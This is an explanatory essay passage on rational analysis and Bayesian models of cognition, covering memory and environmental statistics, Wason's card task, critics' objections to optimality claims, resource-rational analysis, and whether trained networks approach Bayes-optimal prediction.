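The other reservation is that the environment's structure may not be the cause of memory's structure. Anderson and Schooler believe it is, but they allow that the match might be an accident. Memory could also have shaped the environment they measured, because people wrote the headlines and the mail, and people tend to bring up what they remember.

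Stevens, Marewski and colleagues (2016), in *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, extended the analysis to another species, using 19 years of observations of which wild chimpanzees spent time together. Future meetings varied linearly with the number of meetings in the past 15 days and as a power function of the time since the last one. An earlier study of 40 people who recorded their social contacts for 100 days had found the same two patterns. Stevens and colleagues then reanalyzed existing data on chimpanzee memory and found similar patterns there. This makes it less likely that the match between memory and the environment is a coincidence, but it doesn't show that the environment shaped memory, since chimpanzees have some say in whom they meet.

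### What larger databases changed

Anderson later built the analysis into ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. In ACT-R, the logarithm of a memory's need odds is

A = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d)),

where each t is the time since one past use and d sets the rate of forgetting. Take d = 0.5. A memory that someone used 1, 4 and 16 days ago has need odds of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, compared with 1 for a memory used only yesterday. Each use adds its share separately, whatever the pattern of the others. As Stevens and colleagues note, the equation predicts memory accuracy remarkably well across many tasks.

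The early databases were too small to test such formulas closely. They could show that two curves had the same general shape, but not what happens to a word with a particular history of appearances. Anderson, Schooler and three colleagues returned to the problem in *The environmental basis of memory* (2023), using tweets from popular sources and comments from popular sections of Reddit. The two collections had very similar statistics, which also agreed with the older, smaller studies. But none of the existing mathematical models of memory they tried predicted well when a word would appear again.

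A new model, based on the one from 1989, did better. One important variable was range, the span of time over which an item occurs. Two words might each have appeared ten times, most recently yesterday, but one over a week and the other over a year. The team discovered that range mattered by searching the tweets and comments, and the model that includes it also better predicted the results of many different memory experiments.

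Range was found in the environmental data first and then proved useful for memory. This supports the method in a way that the matching curves from 1991 don't, because psychologists already knew the shape of the forgetting curve when they looked for it in headlines. The result also shows that the earlier agreement was quite coarse. The environment did have the reported regularities, but models that reproduced them could still predict it poorly in detail.

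### Choosing cards

Human reasoning seems much less likely to be optimal than memory. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a famous puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 2 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

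The rule has the form "if p then q", where p is a vowel and q is an even number. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break it, so the logical answer is to turn the A (p) and the 7 (not-q). In results from 1970, only 4 percent of people chose those two cards. The most common choice was the A and the 2, which 46 percent chose, and another 33 percent chose the A alone. Turning the 2 looks pointless, because the rule doesn't say that an even number needs a vowel behind it.

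In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people are sensibly solving a different problem. *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior* (Chater and Oaksford, 2000) compares the puzzle to choosing an experiment. Suppose the hypothesis is that eating tripe makes people sick. One could ask a person who has eaten tripe, one who hasn't, one who is sick, or one who is well. The best choice is the person whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis.

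To make this exact, take two hypotheses with even odds. Under the first, everyone who eats tripe gets sick. Under the second, tripe and sickness have nothing to do with each other. The uncertainty about the hypotheses, in bits, is

I = −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H),

which is 1 bit for even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain from a question is the average amount by which the answer reduces I. Suppose also that 10 percent of people eat tripe, and that 10 percent of those who don't are sick anyway.

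If the rule is true, the tripe eater (the p card) is certainly sick. If tripe is irrelevant, the probability of sickness is 0.1. The overall probability of hearing "sick" is 0.55, and that answer raises the probability of the rule from 0.5 to about 0.91, leaving 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Hearing "not sick" refutes the rule and leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, down from 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.76 bits.

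Asking someone who hasn't eaten tripe (not-p) provides no information about the rule, because the chance of sickness is 10 percent under both hypotheses. Asking a sick person (q) has an expected gain of 0.16 bits, because the chance that this person ate tripe is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 53 percent, if the rule is true and 10 percent if tripe is irrelevant. Asking a healthy person (not-q) has an expected gain of only 0.05 bits. A healthy person who had eaten tripe would refute the rule, but so few people eat tripe that the chance of getting this answer is only 5 percent.

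The order is therefore p, q, not-q, not-p, which matches people's preferences. The match holds for most individuals as well as for the totals. Someone who follows this order will choose p alone, p and q, or all three of p, q and not-q, and 86 percent of the people in the 1970 results made one of these choices.

A simpler explanation of the same choices is that people pick the cards the rule mentions. The rule mentions a vowel and an even number, and most people turn over those cards. Chater and Oaksford reply in effect that their model covers much more than the basic puzzle, including versions in which the rule contains a "not" and versions about what people are permitted to do. But other researchers had published nearly all of those results by 1994, so here too the model fits what was already known. The model also ranks the cards without explaining why one person stops after the first and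 another goes on to the second.

### Are vowels rare?

The main dispute is over the two figures of 10 percent. Chater and Oaksford assume that both p and q are rare, and the order depends on this assumption. The table applies the same calculation to three sets of assumptions. In each column, the first figure is the probability of p and the second is the probability of q when p is absent.

| Card | Both rare (0.1, 0.1) | Real letters and numbers (0.19, 0.5) | Both common (0.5, 0.5) | People who chose it in 1970 |
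|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (the A) | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | at least 90% |
| q (the 2) | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.02 bits | at least 53% |
| not-q (the 7) | 0.05 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.31 bits | at least 11% |
| not-p (the K) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | at most 10% |

Five of the 26 letters are vowels and half of all numbers are even. At those frequencies, turning over the 7 is expected to provide about six times as much information as turning over the 2, so the best choice after the A is the 7, as logicians recommend. If vowels and even numbers each have a probability of one half, the A and the 7 tie as the most informative cards. Someone who took Wason's cards at face value and tried to learn as much as possible from them would therefore choose differently from most people in the experiment.

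Chater and Oaksford defend rarity as a sensible default because most everyday rules are about uncommon things. The rule "if it's a raven, it's black" is an example, since few things are ravens and few are black. They also argue that people are adapted to the natural world, not to laboratory puzzles, and so treat a strange task as if it were a more familiar one. That may well be right, but the researcher then has to decide which familiar task people have in mind, and in this case the decision determines whether the prediction succeeds. A memory researcher can count headlines, but it is much harder to count the conditional rules a person has met in a lifetime and find out how often their parts were true.

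The assumption does lead to a testable prediction. If p and q have the same probability, the q card is worth more than the not-q card when that probability is below a threshold of just under 0.2, and less when it is above. People who know that both properties are common should therefore shift from q toward not-q. They would have no reason to shift if they were picking cards out of a habit of choosing the ones the rule mentions.

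### Predictions made in advance

The forgetting curve, the spacing effect, the chimpanzees' memory and the choices in Wason's puzzle were all known before anyone derived them as optimal behavior. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, rational analysis has mostly reconstructed results after the fact. Its example of a new prediction comes from a 1997 paper by Schooler and Anderson, and concerns how memory for a word depends on the combination of how recently a person met it and how strongly the present context suggests it.

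In earlier experiments, reported in *Recency and Context*, Schooler and Anderson (1993) tested a prediction from the theory's assumption that a memory's need odds equal the odds given its history multiplied by a factor for the context. The word "AIDS" appeared in 1.8 percent of *New York Times* headlines but in 75 percent of those that contained "virus", so seeing "virus" makes "AIDS" about 41 times as likely. If history and context multiply in this way, a strong context should raise the odds by the same factor whether a person last saw the word a minute ago or an hour ago. The forgetting curves for strong and weak contexts should therefore be parallel on a graph with logarithmic scales.

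In the environment, the exponents for strong and weak contexts were nearly equal. They were 0.50 with a strong context and 0.52 with a weak one for speech to children, and 0.44 and 0.54 for headlines. Schooler and Anderson then ran three experiments with 71 people in all. The participants read headlines and sorted them into international, national and local news. After sorting a headline, they saw a cue word followed by the first two letters of another word, which they had to complete with a word from an earlier headline.

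A strong cue made recall more likely overall and also slowed forgetting, so the curves were not parallel. Doubling the number of trials since a person had read the word cut the odds of recall by about 8 percent after a strong cue and 14 percent after a weak one. This difference was only marginally significant, but a fourth experiment with other materials found a clearer one, 27 percent against 36 percent. The headlines had shown a slight difference in the same direction, but it was too small to account for the difference in people's recall.

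Schooler and Anderson also report that the need odds from the headlines accounted for 94 percent of the variance in recall across the conditions of the first three experiments. This close fit is compatible with the failed prediction of parallel curves. Recall was better with strong cues and with short delays, and any theory that got those two facts right would account for much of the variance. This theory, unlike others, had also predicted that the curves would be parallel.

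More recent work makes more demanding predictions. In a continuous recognition experiment, people see a long stream of items and report whether each has appeared before. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?*, a conference abstract, describes an algorithm that uses the statistics of Twitter and Reddit to predict, in advance, how quickly people will recognize items in any experiment of this type. The algorithm relies on a "reciprocal square-root law" of optimal retrieval. One way to derive such a law is to assume that the mind divides a fixed amount of processing among its memories, and that each memory's retrieval time is inversely proportional to its share. The average retrieval time is then shortest when the shares are proportional to the square roots of the need probabilities. A memory that people need four times as often gets twice the share and takes half as long to retrieve. Unlike the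 1991 analysis, this derivation fixes the exponent relating retrieval time to need probability, at −1/2.

Anderson and colleagues published an experiment on these lines in February 2026. According to Omnicuris' summary, *Environmental patterns predict memory performance*, how easily people recognized words correlated highly with how probable the words were in the environment. The team also applied a general version of the algorithm to words in natural, random and evenly spaced orders, and it successfully predicted results from other kinds of experiment. The evenly spaced orders are an especially useful test because words on social media don't recur at regular intervals, so an algorithm that only reproduced patterns on Twitter would have no particular reason to work on them.

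## What did critics of these optimality models object, and what was the answer?

Rational analysis predicted the usual choices in Wason's card puzzle only because Chater and Oaksford assumed that people treat the puzzle like an everyday task about uncommon things. From 2011, several psychologists argued that optimality models depended on such convenient assumptions too often. They mostly targeted Bayesian models, which had become popular. Bowers and Davis report in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* that a search for "Bayesian" in *Psychological Review*, a leading journal of psychological theory, found 51 articles, 35 of them published between 2005 and 2011.

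### Looking only outside the head

Matt Jones and Bradley Love started the argument with *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They used "Bayesian Fundamentalism" to mean explaining behavior from rational principles alone, without the processes and representations in the mind and brain, and "Bayesian Enlightenment" to mean combining those principles with an account of how the mind works. Anderson's rational analysis is close to the fundamentalist end, since he wanted to predict behavior from the structure of the environment instead of that of the mind.

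Jones and Love compared this program with two earlier movements. Behaviorists also tried to predict behavior from the environment without discussing what goes on in the head. Evolutionary psychologists explain mental traits as good solutions to problems that our ancestors faced. Nobody can observe those ancestors' lives in much detail, so it is easy to imagine a problem that a given trait would have solved. Jones and Love thought that Bayesian modelers did something similar when they assumed what an environment was like without measuring it. They also thought that several rational models could often fit the same task, in which case the success of one is weak evidence that it is right.

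Six prominent modelers (Chater, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that the fundamentalists Jones and Love described did not exist. They said Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, pay close attention to the environment, and rigorously compare models. In their view, Jones and Love were recommending what the field already did.

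Jones and Love (2011) responded to this and other commentaries in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*. They noted that nearly everyone now agreed that the models needed grounding in mechanism. But some commentators claimed both that all Bayesian models already had such grounding and that critics should judge the models only as descriptions of a problem and its solution. Jones and Love called this contradictory, and they seem to be right, because anyone who wants credit for a claim about the mechanism has to let evidence about the mechanism count against it.

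### One cutoff, three explanations

In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian models "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how, for example, the leopard got its spots. They objected that a modeler can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utilities (how good or bad each outcome is) until the model matches what people do.

The faint-spot task, in which the best cutoff was 1 when the spot appeared on half of the trials, shows how easily this can happen. Suppose someone's cutoff in that condition is 0.45 instead. This is optimal for a person who believes the spot appears on 75 percent of trials. It is also optimal for a person who believes the spot appears on half of them but considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, and for a person who has the right prior and minds both mistakes equally but thinks a spot produces an average response of 0.9 when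 the true average is 2.

The first explanation changes the prior, the second changes the utilities and the third changes the likelihood, and the person's answers in this one condition can't distinguish them. An experimenter can remove some of the freedom to choose these quantities by announcing how often the spot appears and paying for correct answers. In studies of reasoning or language, the researcher often has to guess all three quantities.

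Bowers and Davis found published models with this kind of flexibility. "Motion illusions as optimal percepts" (2002) explained several illusions of motion as the best guesses of a Bayesian observer, but it added a function that converted the image's actual contrast into perceived contrast to match people's judgments more closely. The title emphasized the optimality, not the added function. Dennis Norris's "Bayesian reader", a model of how people recognize written words, used word frequency as its prior. Norris noted that the prior could also include other factors, such as the age at which people learn a word, if that was needed to fit the data.

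Griffiths, Chater, Norris and a colleague replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that critics had confused the Bayesian framework with the models that people build in it. Experiments can show that a specific Bayesian model is wrong. But the framework is a set of tools for building models, and no single experiment could refute it, any more than one could refute the germ theory of disease. Scientists keep a framework as long as it leads to models that make successful new predictions, and drop it when the models need constant patching.

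They also denied that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Someone who builds a neural network model of the mind chooses an architecture, a learning algorithm, starting weights and training examples, all of which can affect the result. A Bayesian modeler has to state the prior and the likelihood openly, so these choices are easier to notice.

Word recognition illustrates what the Bayesian approach can add. People recognize common words faster, and the time falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. Other modelers had built the logarithm in because it fit the data, but in a Bayesian model it follows from the calculation. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each piece of evidence, so their logarithms add. If evidence arrives at a steady rate and the reader recognizes a word when the total reaches a fixed threshold, a word that is ten times as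 common starts a fixed distance closer to the threshold. An increase from 1 to 10 occurrences per million therefore saves as much time as an increase from 10 to 100.

Bowers and Davis replied that they had never said Bayesian models had more free choices than others, and had objected only to the belief that they had fewer. They agreed with defenders of Bayesian models that the critical question about a framework is whether it is productive, but said that these models rarely make a new prediction that other models miss. By this standard, the derivation of the logarithm is some evidence in the framework's favor, but modelers already knew about the logarithm, and a prior that may later include the age of learning is less impressive than one fixed to word counts in advance.

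### Does anyone claim that people are optimal?

Much of the exchange was about what Bayesian modelers had claimed. Griffiths and colleagues wrote that not even the most fervent Bayesian believes that people are optimal. Modelers compare people with the optimal solution to explain behavior by its function. A close match suggests that people may behave as they do because it solves the problem well, but it doesn't imply that the brain performs the optimal calculation, which is often impossible. For example, people have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor and can recognize between 1,000 and 10,000 odors, so no brain could calculate the exact probabilities for every pattern of receptor activity.

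Bowers and Davis distinguished "theoretical" Bayesians, who think the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian calculations, from "methodological" Bayesians, who use the optimal solution only as a tool for studying behavior. Griffiths and colleagues placed nearly everyone in the second group. Bowers and Davis found this hard to reconcile with the many papers that have "optimal" in their titles. They suspected that the field would have caused much less excitement if researchers had always described their work so modestly.

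They also doubted that the modest version was very useful. Any system that learns from experience will use its past to interpret new evidence, so a Bayesian model and an ordinary learning model will usually make similar predictions. Where the two differ, people tend to differ from both. Knowing the exact optimum adds little unless it reveals something that the learning model doesn't predict.

Critics also objected that starting from the task gives biology and evolution only a minor role in constraining theories. Griffiths and colleagues answered that starting with function doesn't mean stopping there, and cited experiments in which neurons combined signals according to how reliable each signal was. Bowers and Davis pointed to a 2011 review that found little experimental support for any particular theory of how the nervous system represents uncertainty.

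### A prediction about chains of people

Griffiths and colleagues did have an example of a new, general prediction. If people learn by Bayesian inference, information passed from person to person should change until it matches the learners' prior, whatever the information was at the start. This should hold for languages, pictures, or anything else that people learn from one another.

Suppose, for example, that learners consider two rules, A and B, and give A a prior probability of 0.8. Someone who has learned rule A produces an A-like example 90 percent of the time, and someone who has learned rule B does so 10 percent of the time. Each learner sees one example from the previous learner. After an A-like example, the probability of rule A is 0.72 / 0.74, or 97 percent. After a B-like example, it is 0.08 / 0.26, or 31 percent.

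If a chain starts with a person who holds rule B, and each learner picks a rule at random with these probabilities, the chance of holding rule A is 37 percent for the first learner, 57 percent for the second and 68 percent for the third. It levels off at 80 percent, which is the prior probability of rule A. It would level off at the same value if the chain started with rule A. Researchers can therefore use such chains to measure people's priors, which partly answers the complaint that modelers make them up.

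However, the result depends on how learners turn probabilities into choices, even when they calculate the same probabilities from the same evidence. If each learner adopts the more probable rule instead of picking at random according to the probabilities, an A-like example always leads to rule A and a B-like example to rule B. The chance of holding rule A then levels off at 50 percent, and the chain no longer reveals the prior.

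### What does "blue" refer to?

The step from probabilities to choices was central to the next round of criticism. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, argued that modelers choose among decision rules without a guiding principle. (Davis here is Ernest Davis of New York University, not Bowers's co-author.) One of their examples is a 2012 experiment on communication by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman.

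In one display, people saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. They imagined that a speaker had used the word "blue" to refer to one of the objects, and divided $100 among the objects according to which one they thought the speaker meant. Frank and Goodman's model assumes that a speaker prefers specific words. A word's specificity is 1 divided by the number of objects it fits, so "circle" has a specificity of 1, while "blue" and "square" each have 1/2.

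If speakers choose words in proportion to specificity, someone who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds and "blue" one-third of the time. Someone who means the blue square says "blue" half of the time. A listener who hears "blue" also needs a prior, which Frank and Goodman estimated by experiment. Their prediction for this display corresponds to a prior under which the speaker is twice as likely to mean the circle as the square. The weights are then 2 × 1/3 for the circle and 1 × 1/2 for the square, a ratio of 4 to 3. The model therefore predicts bets of $57 on the circle and $43 on the square, which is very close to what people bet.

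Under standard decision theory, by contrast, an agent always takes the option with the highest expected value. A speaker who follows this rule and means the circle always says "circle", so a listener who hears "blue" can be certain that the speaker means the blue square. If the speaker instead chooses words in proportion to their specificity and only the listener follows standard decision theory, the listener bets everything on the circle.

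| How the speaker picks a word | How the listener bets | Bet on the blue square | Bet on the blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to specificity | In proportion to probability | $43 | $57 |
| Always the most specific word | By either rule | $100 | $0 |
| In proportion to specificity | Everything on the likeliest object | $0 | $100 |

All three versions are Bayesian, but only the first fits people's answers. Marcus and Davis considered the other two easier to justify in advance, and concluded that it was wrong to call those answers optimal. They also thought the wording of the experiment encouraged people to divide their bets. People playing the speaker had to bet on each word according to how likely they would be to use it, and they put 67 percent on "circle". Marcus and Davis suspected that everyone would have answered "circle" if asked directly which word they would use.

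The criticism of the word "optimal" is fair, although the best way to bet depends on the payoff. If winnings are proportional to the bet, it is best to put everything on the most likely object. If the payoff is the logarithm of the amount bet on the correct object, it is best to divide the money in proportion to the probabilities, for the same reason that average log loss is lowest when forecasts match the true frequencies. An imaginary $100 has no real payoff, so the experiment doesn't establish which way of betting is best.

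Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended the models in *Relevant and Robust*. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis concede that Goodman and colleagues had a good reply about the communication experiments. Frank, Goodman and others had used the same rule for turning probabilities into choices throughout that line of work. A rule carried over from earlier studies can't have been adjusted to fit the new one, so the match with people's bets is better evidence than Marcus and Davis first allowed.

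But Marcus and Davis maintained that nothing governed the choice of answer rule across the field. Some models return the most probable answer, some sample answers in proportion to their probability, and others return the median. One model of how people predict a bouncing ball used the most probable answer, while a model of a very similar task used two graded rules with four numbers tuned to fit the data. Goodman and colleagues had replied that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", which Marcus and Davis thought avoided the problem. If every study defines "optimal" differently, many findings of optimal behavior together provide little evidence for a general claim that people behave optimally.

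Theorists also choose which hypotheses to include. In one well-known model of infants playing with squeaky toys, the infants choose among four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 that were about equally plausible, from which a theorist could have built more than 7,500 equally justified Bayesian models. This number measures how much freedom the theorist had, but not how many of the models would have fit the infants' behavior, which would be more useful to know.

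Some Bayesian modelers acknowledged the general problem. Frank (2013), replying to another critic, wrote that claims of optimality strike many researchers as unsupported and unfalsifiable because modelers rarely specify the problem and the model's assumptions independently.

### When measuring the environment is not enough

Griffiths and colleagues agreed that a claim of optimality needs tight constraints, and cited a study by Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) that had them. People in that study made everyday predictions, such as how long a poem is if a friend's favorite line is line 5. The prior came from the actual lengths of poems in an online collection, so it wasn't chosen to fit people's answers.

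Marcus and Davis objected that, besides the prior, the model assumed that a favorite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. In a collection of favorite passages, they found that most were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. Learning that a friend's favorite is line 5 is then a strong hint that the poem has only five lines, which greatly changes the best prediction.

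Similarly, people in the study predicted the total earnings of a movie that had made $10 million so far. The model treated a movie as equally likely to come up at any point in its earnings. But blockbusters earn much of their money very quickly. *The Dark Knight* made $158 million in its first three days, so hardly anyone could have heard that it had made $10 million. A movie with $10 million is therefore more likely to be a small one near the end of its run, so on this view people's predictions were too high.

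The study's graph for poems also made the match look better than it was, because it showed total length, and a poem with a fifth line must have at least five lines. When Marcus and Davis plotted only the number of lines still to come, the model still had some predictive value, but people's answers clearly differed from its predictions.

These objections show that a researcher has to know how a particular case reaches the person, as well as how often things occur, because how the case reaches them determines the likelihood. The objections don't prove that people reason badly about poems and movies, since nobody measured how people think such questions arise.

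### Towers and balance beams

Marcus and Davis's other main objection was that researchers had picked tasks on which people do well. In one study, people looked at computer-drawn towers of blocks and judged whether they would fall. A model closely predicted their answers by combining correct Newtonian physics with errors in perceiving the blocks' positions. The researchers suggested that people generally use Newtonian principles when they reason about physical objects.

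Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same physics. People have to judge which side of a beam will go down when weights hang at various distances from the middle. With any reasonable amount of error in seeing the weights and distances, the model predicted that people would get a wide range of these problems right every time. Yet children and many adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the middle. In another experiment, most people thought that a rock whirled on a string and released would keep curving, when it actually flies off in a straight line.

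One weakness of the comparison, which Marcus and Davis partly acknowledge, is that the people who judged the towers were MIT students, who might also have done better than most people on balance beams. Testing the same people on both tasks would be more convincing. Still, the original claim was about physical reasoning in general, and existing research on other physical problems already gave good reason to doubt it.

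Marcus and Davis listed similar pairs of successes and failures for other abilities. Memory fits the statistics of the environment, but eyewitnesses make serious errors. People extrapolate well from some small samples, but their estimates can shift toward an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. A researcher who reports only the successes will overstate how well the method works, even if every reported success is genuine. Marcus and Davis suggested thoroughly studying one area with evidence on both sides to find out which tasks people do well and why.

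When people do badly on a task, a modeler can still claim that they were answering a different question. Most people think that the coin flips THTHTHHT are more likely than eight tails in a row, although a fair coin produces each sequence with a probability of 1/256. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested that people are judging which sequence is better evidence of a fair coin. By that standard, the common answer is correct. Marcus and Davis replied, about this case and Wason's cards, that people would still be making a mistake, because they would have misunderstood the question. Such an explanation needs independent evidence that people understood the question in the proposed way.

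### Rivals that don't calculate probabilities

A good fit also means less if nobody has checked whether a simpler model would fit equally well. Bowers and Davis complained that Bayesian modelers rarely make this comparison and often choose weak alternatives when they do. Griffiths and colleagues gave several counterexamples, including a study of visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives.

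They added that some comparisons between models make little sense. A physicist might explain bird flight with aerodynamics, while a biologist explains it with muscles and bones. Both could be right, so a better fit for the biologist's model would be no reason to reject the physicist's. This is a good defense of functional explanations, but it helps less with predicting behavior, because if two models predict different behavior in a new situation, at least one of them is wrong.

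Probability matching is a useful test case because both critics and defenders of optimality models discussed it. Suppose that on each trial a reward is behind door A with probability 0.7 and otherwise behind door B. Someone who always chooses A wins 70 percent of the time. People often choose A on only about 70 percent of trials, and so win about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent, of the time.

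Bowers and Davis explained matching with a neural network that uses no probabilities. It repeats a choice until that choice goes unrewarded, then switches. If A is rewarded on 70 percent of trials and B on 30 percent, the network stays with A 70 percent of the time after choosing A and switches to A 70 percent of the time after choosing B. It therefore chooses A on 70 percent of trials, which matches how often A is rewarded.

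Griffiths and colleagues offered another explanation, based on work by Edward Vul and others. Perhaps people sample a single possible outcome from their beliefs and act on it. Someone who believes that A has a 70 percent chance would then choose A 70 percent of the time. Griffiths and colleagues argued that sampling, unlike rewards alone, also explains why the spread of answers across people in the study of everyday predictions resembled the Bayesian model's probabilities.

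The two explanations predict the same average behavior with the doors, so the 70 percent figure can't distinguish them, but the order of the choices can. A person following the switching rule always chooses the door that had the reward last time, while a person who samples from settled beliefs chooses without regard to the last trial. Griffiths and colleagues noted that an algorithm based on the switching rule can produce samples from Bayesian probabilities, so the two approaches may be closer than they seem, but it's still necessary to look at the order of the choices.

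### Putting the limits into the optimum

If drawing samples takes time and effort, the best strategy may be to choose after drawing only one. A person who chooses A only 70 percent of the time then does worse than an ideal observer with unlimited computation, but may be making the best use of a limited mind. This is the idea behind resource-rational analysis, which looks for the best use of limited computation instead of the best possible answer. It develops the part of Anderson's method that dealt with computational limits, about which Anderson assumed as little as possible.

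Formally, let M be the set of procedures that a system could run. The resource-rational procedure is the m in M with the highest value of

E[U(m)] − C(m),

where E[U(m)] is the expected value of the results and C(m) is the cost of the computation. The limits can enter through the cost or through the set M. A closely related approach, called computational rationality, emphasizes the set, and asks which of the programs that a particular machine can run would do best in its environment.

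For the two doors, each procedure draws some number of samples and chooses the door that comes up more often. With one sample, the person picks A with probability 0.7 and wins 58 percent of the time. With three samples, the person picks A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78, and wins 61.4 percent of the time. The two extra samples add only 3.4 percentage points to the chance of winning, so they are worth drawing only if each means giving up less than about 1.7 percent of the value of a win.

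Under this model, 70 percent is the right answer for a range of costs, and the model explains why people don't always take the best option. But it also gives the modeler a new number to adjust, so Simon's complaint about the extra assumptions in Anderson's first model of memory applies here too. The table shows the best number of samples for different costs.

| Cost of one sample, as a share of the value of a win | Best number of samples | How often the person chooses A |
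|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (guess) | 50% |
| 2% | 1 | 70% |
| 1.5% | 3 | 78% |
| 1% | 5 | 84% |
| 0.5% | 9 | 90% |
| 0% | No limit | 100% |

A researcher can call people resource-rational whether they choose A 84 percent of the time or 70 percent, by assuming a sampling cost of 1 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second. Unless someone has measured that cost, hardly any plausible result would count against the model. The objection to adjustable priors therefore also applies to adjustable limits, probably with more force, because researchers can at least check priors by counting headlines or poems.

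But the same model can make a risky prediction if the cost of a sample has to stay fixed. Suppose that people choose A 70 percent of the time for a small prize, and that a separate measurement puts the cost of a sample at 2 percent of that prize. If the prize doubles, the cost falls to 1 percent of it, and the model predicts that people will draw five samples and choose A 84 percent of the time. Griffiths and colleagues predicted more generally that people should choose the best option more often when a correct answer is worth more. The simple switching rule predicts no change, because the size of the prize isn't part of the rule.

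Stengård and van den Berg did something similar when they measured sensory noise in a separate task. This is harder for reasoning because researchers would first have to agree on which steps the mind takes and how much effort each one takes. Marcus and Davis welcomed efforts to add limits, such as those on memory, but also asked for clear criteria for what would *not* count as Bayesian performance. Without such criteria, adding limits makes an optimality model more realistic but also harder to refute.

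### Four conditions for a real test

The dispute suggests four conditions that an optimality model should meet before its success counts for much.

1. **The goal is fixed beforehand.** The researcher decides what counts as a good answer, how bad each mistake is and how probabilities become choices before seeing what people do. Otherwise, a listener who bets $57, $100 or nothing on the blue circle can count as optimal.

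2. **The environment is measured.** This includes how often things occur and how particular cases come up. The study of poems measured the first but assumed the second.

3. **The limits are measured independently.** They can come from a different task, or from one condition of the same task, as long as they stay fixed when the researcher predicts the rest. A sampling cost that changes with every experiment can't do this.

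4. **A non-optimal rival gets the same chance.** The comparison should use a case where the two models disagree, such as a larger prize or the order of people's choices between the doors.

A model can meet all four conditions and still fail. Zhou and colleagues' experiment on line segments came close to meeting them, and a simple straight-line rule outperformed the Bayesian observer. That result is informative because the experiment was a fair test of the Bayesian observer.

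For neural networks, the first two conditions are much easier to meet than the third, because nobody can tell from a network's size how much of the optimal calculation it will learn. Choosing a rival also takes some care. For the network trained on coins with evenly spread biases, a natural rival is a forecaster that reports the share of heads so far. After 60 heads and 40 tails, it forecasts 0.600 and the loss-optimal predictor forecasts 0.598, so a network that matched either would appear to match both. The two forecasts differ more after ten heads in a row, when they are 1.00 and 0.92.

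## Do small networks behave like the best possible predictor for their training data?

A small network trained on artificial data has no other experience, whereas a person comes to an experiment with a lifetime of experience that nobody can fully measure. The researcher writes the program that generates the data, chooses the loss, and can often calculate the best possible forecast at every step. The goal and the environment are therefore known, which meets two of the four conditions for a real test of an optimality model. The researcher can also train the same network again on different data, which is impossible with a person.

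If objective-based prediction failed for small networks trained on such data, there would be little reason to trust it elsewhere, but it could succeed here and still fail for larger networks and messier data.

### Why the Bayesian predictor has the lowest loss

Suppose a program produces each training sequence as in the coin example, by drawing a source from a prior and then drawing symbols from that source. Let B(b) be the probability that a Bayesian predictor with the same prior assigns to b as the next symbol after seeing the opening symbols x. Because the predictor and the program share a prior, B(b) is also the true probability, given only x, that b comes next.

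Now take any predictor, with forecast Q(b). Its expected log loss on the next symbol is

−Σ B(b) log₂ Q(b) = −Σ B(b) log₂ B(b) + Σ B(b) log₂ [B(b) / Q(b)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next symbol, which is the loss that remains even with the best forecast. It doesn't depend on Q. The last term, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. To see why, note that ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Putting Q(b)/B(b) in place of z gives

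Σ B(b) ln [B(b) / Q(b)] ≥ Σ B(b) [1 − Q(b)/B(b)] = Σ B(b) − Σ Q(b) ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the symbols that can occur. Over those symbols, B adds up to 1 and Q to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if Q equals B, so every other forecast has a higher expected loss. This holds after every opening x, and therefore for whole sequences too.

The proof identifies the target of training but doesn't show that a network reaches it. It also covers only sequences from the training distribution. On other sequences, the Bayesian predictor still uses the training prior and may predict badly, and a network may do better or worse. Even within the training distribution, a network's predictions can be far from the Bayesian predictor's after a rare opening, such as ten heads in a row, with almost no effect on its average loss.

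### Networks trained on many tasks

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks behave optimally in practice, using 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next observation in a random series, such as coin flips. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs, where the best strategy sometimes gives up reward now to find out which machine is better. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had freshly drawn parameters, so the network could learn the prior and how to use evidence, but could not memorize the answer to any particular episode.

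Mikulik and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks per task. These networks read one observation at a time and carry a summary forward in an internal state. The study found their behavior virtually indistinguishable from the optimum, and networks with different random starting weights all moved toward the same Bayesian behavior during training. The prediction tasks were easy in one respect, though, because a few numbers, such as the counts of heads and tails for a coin, contain everything relevant about the past.

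### Learning from a prompt

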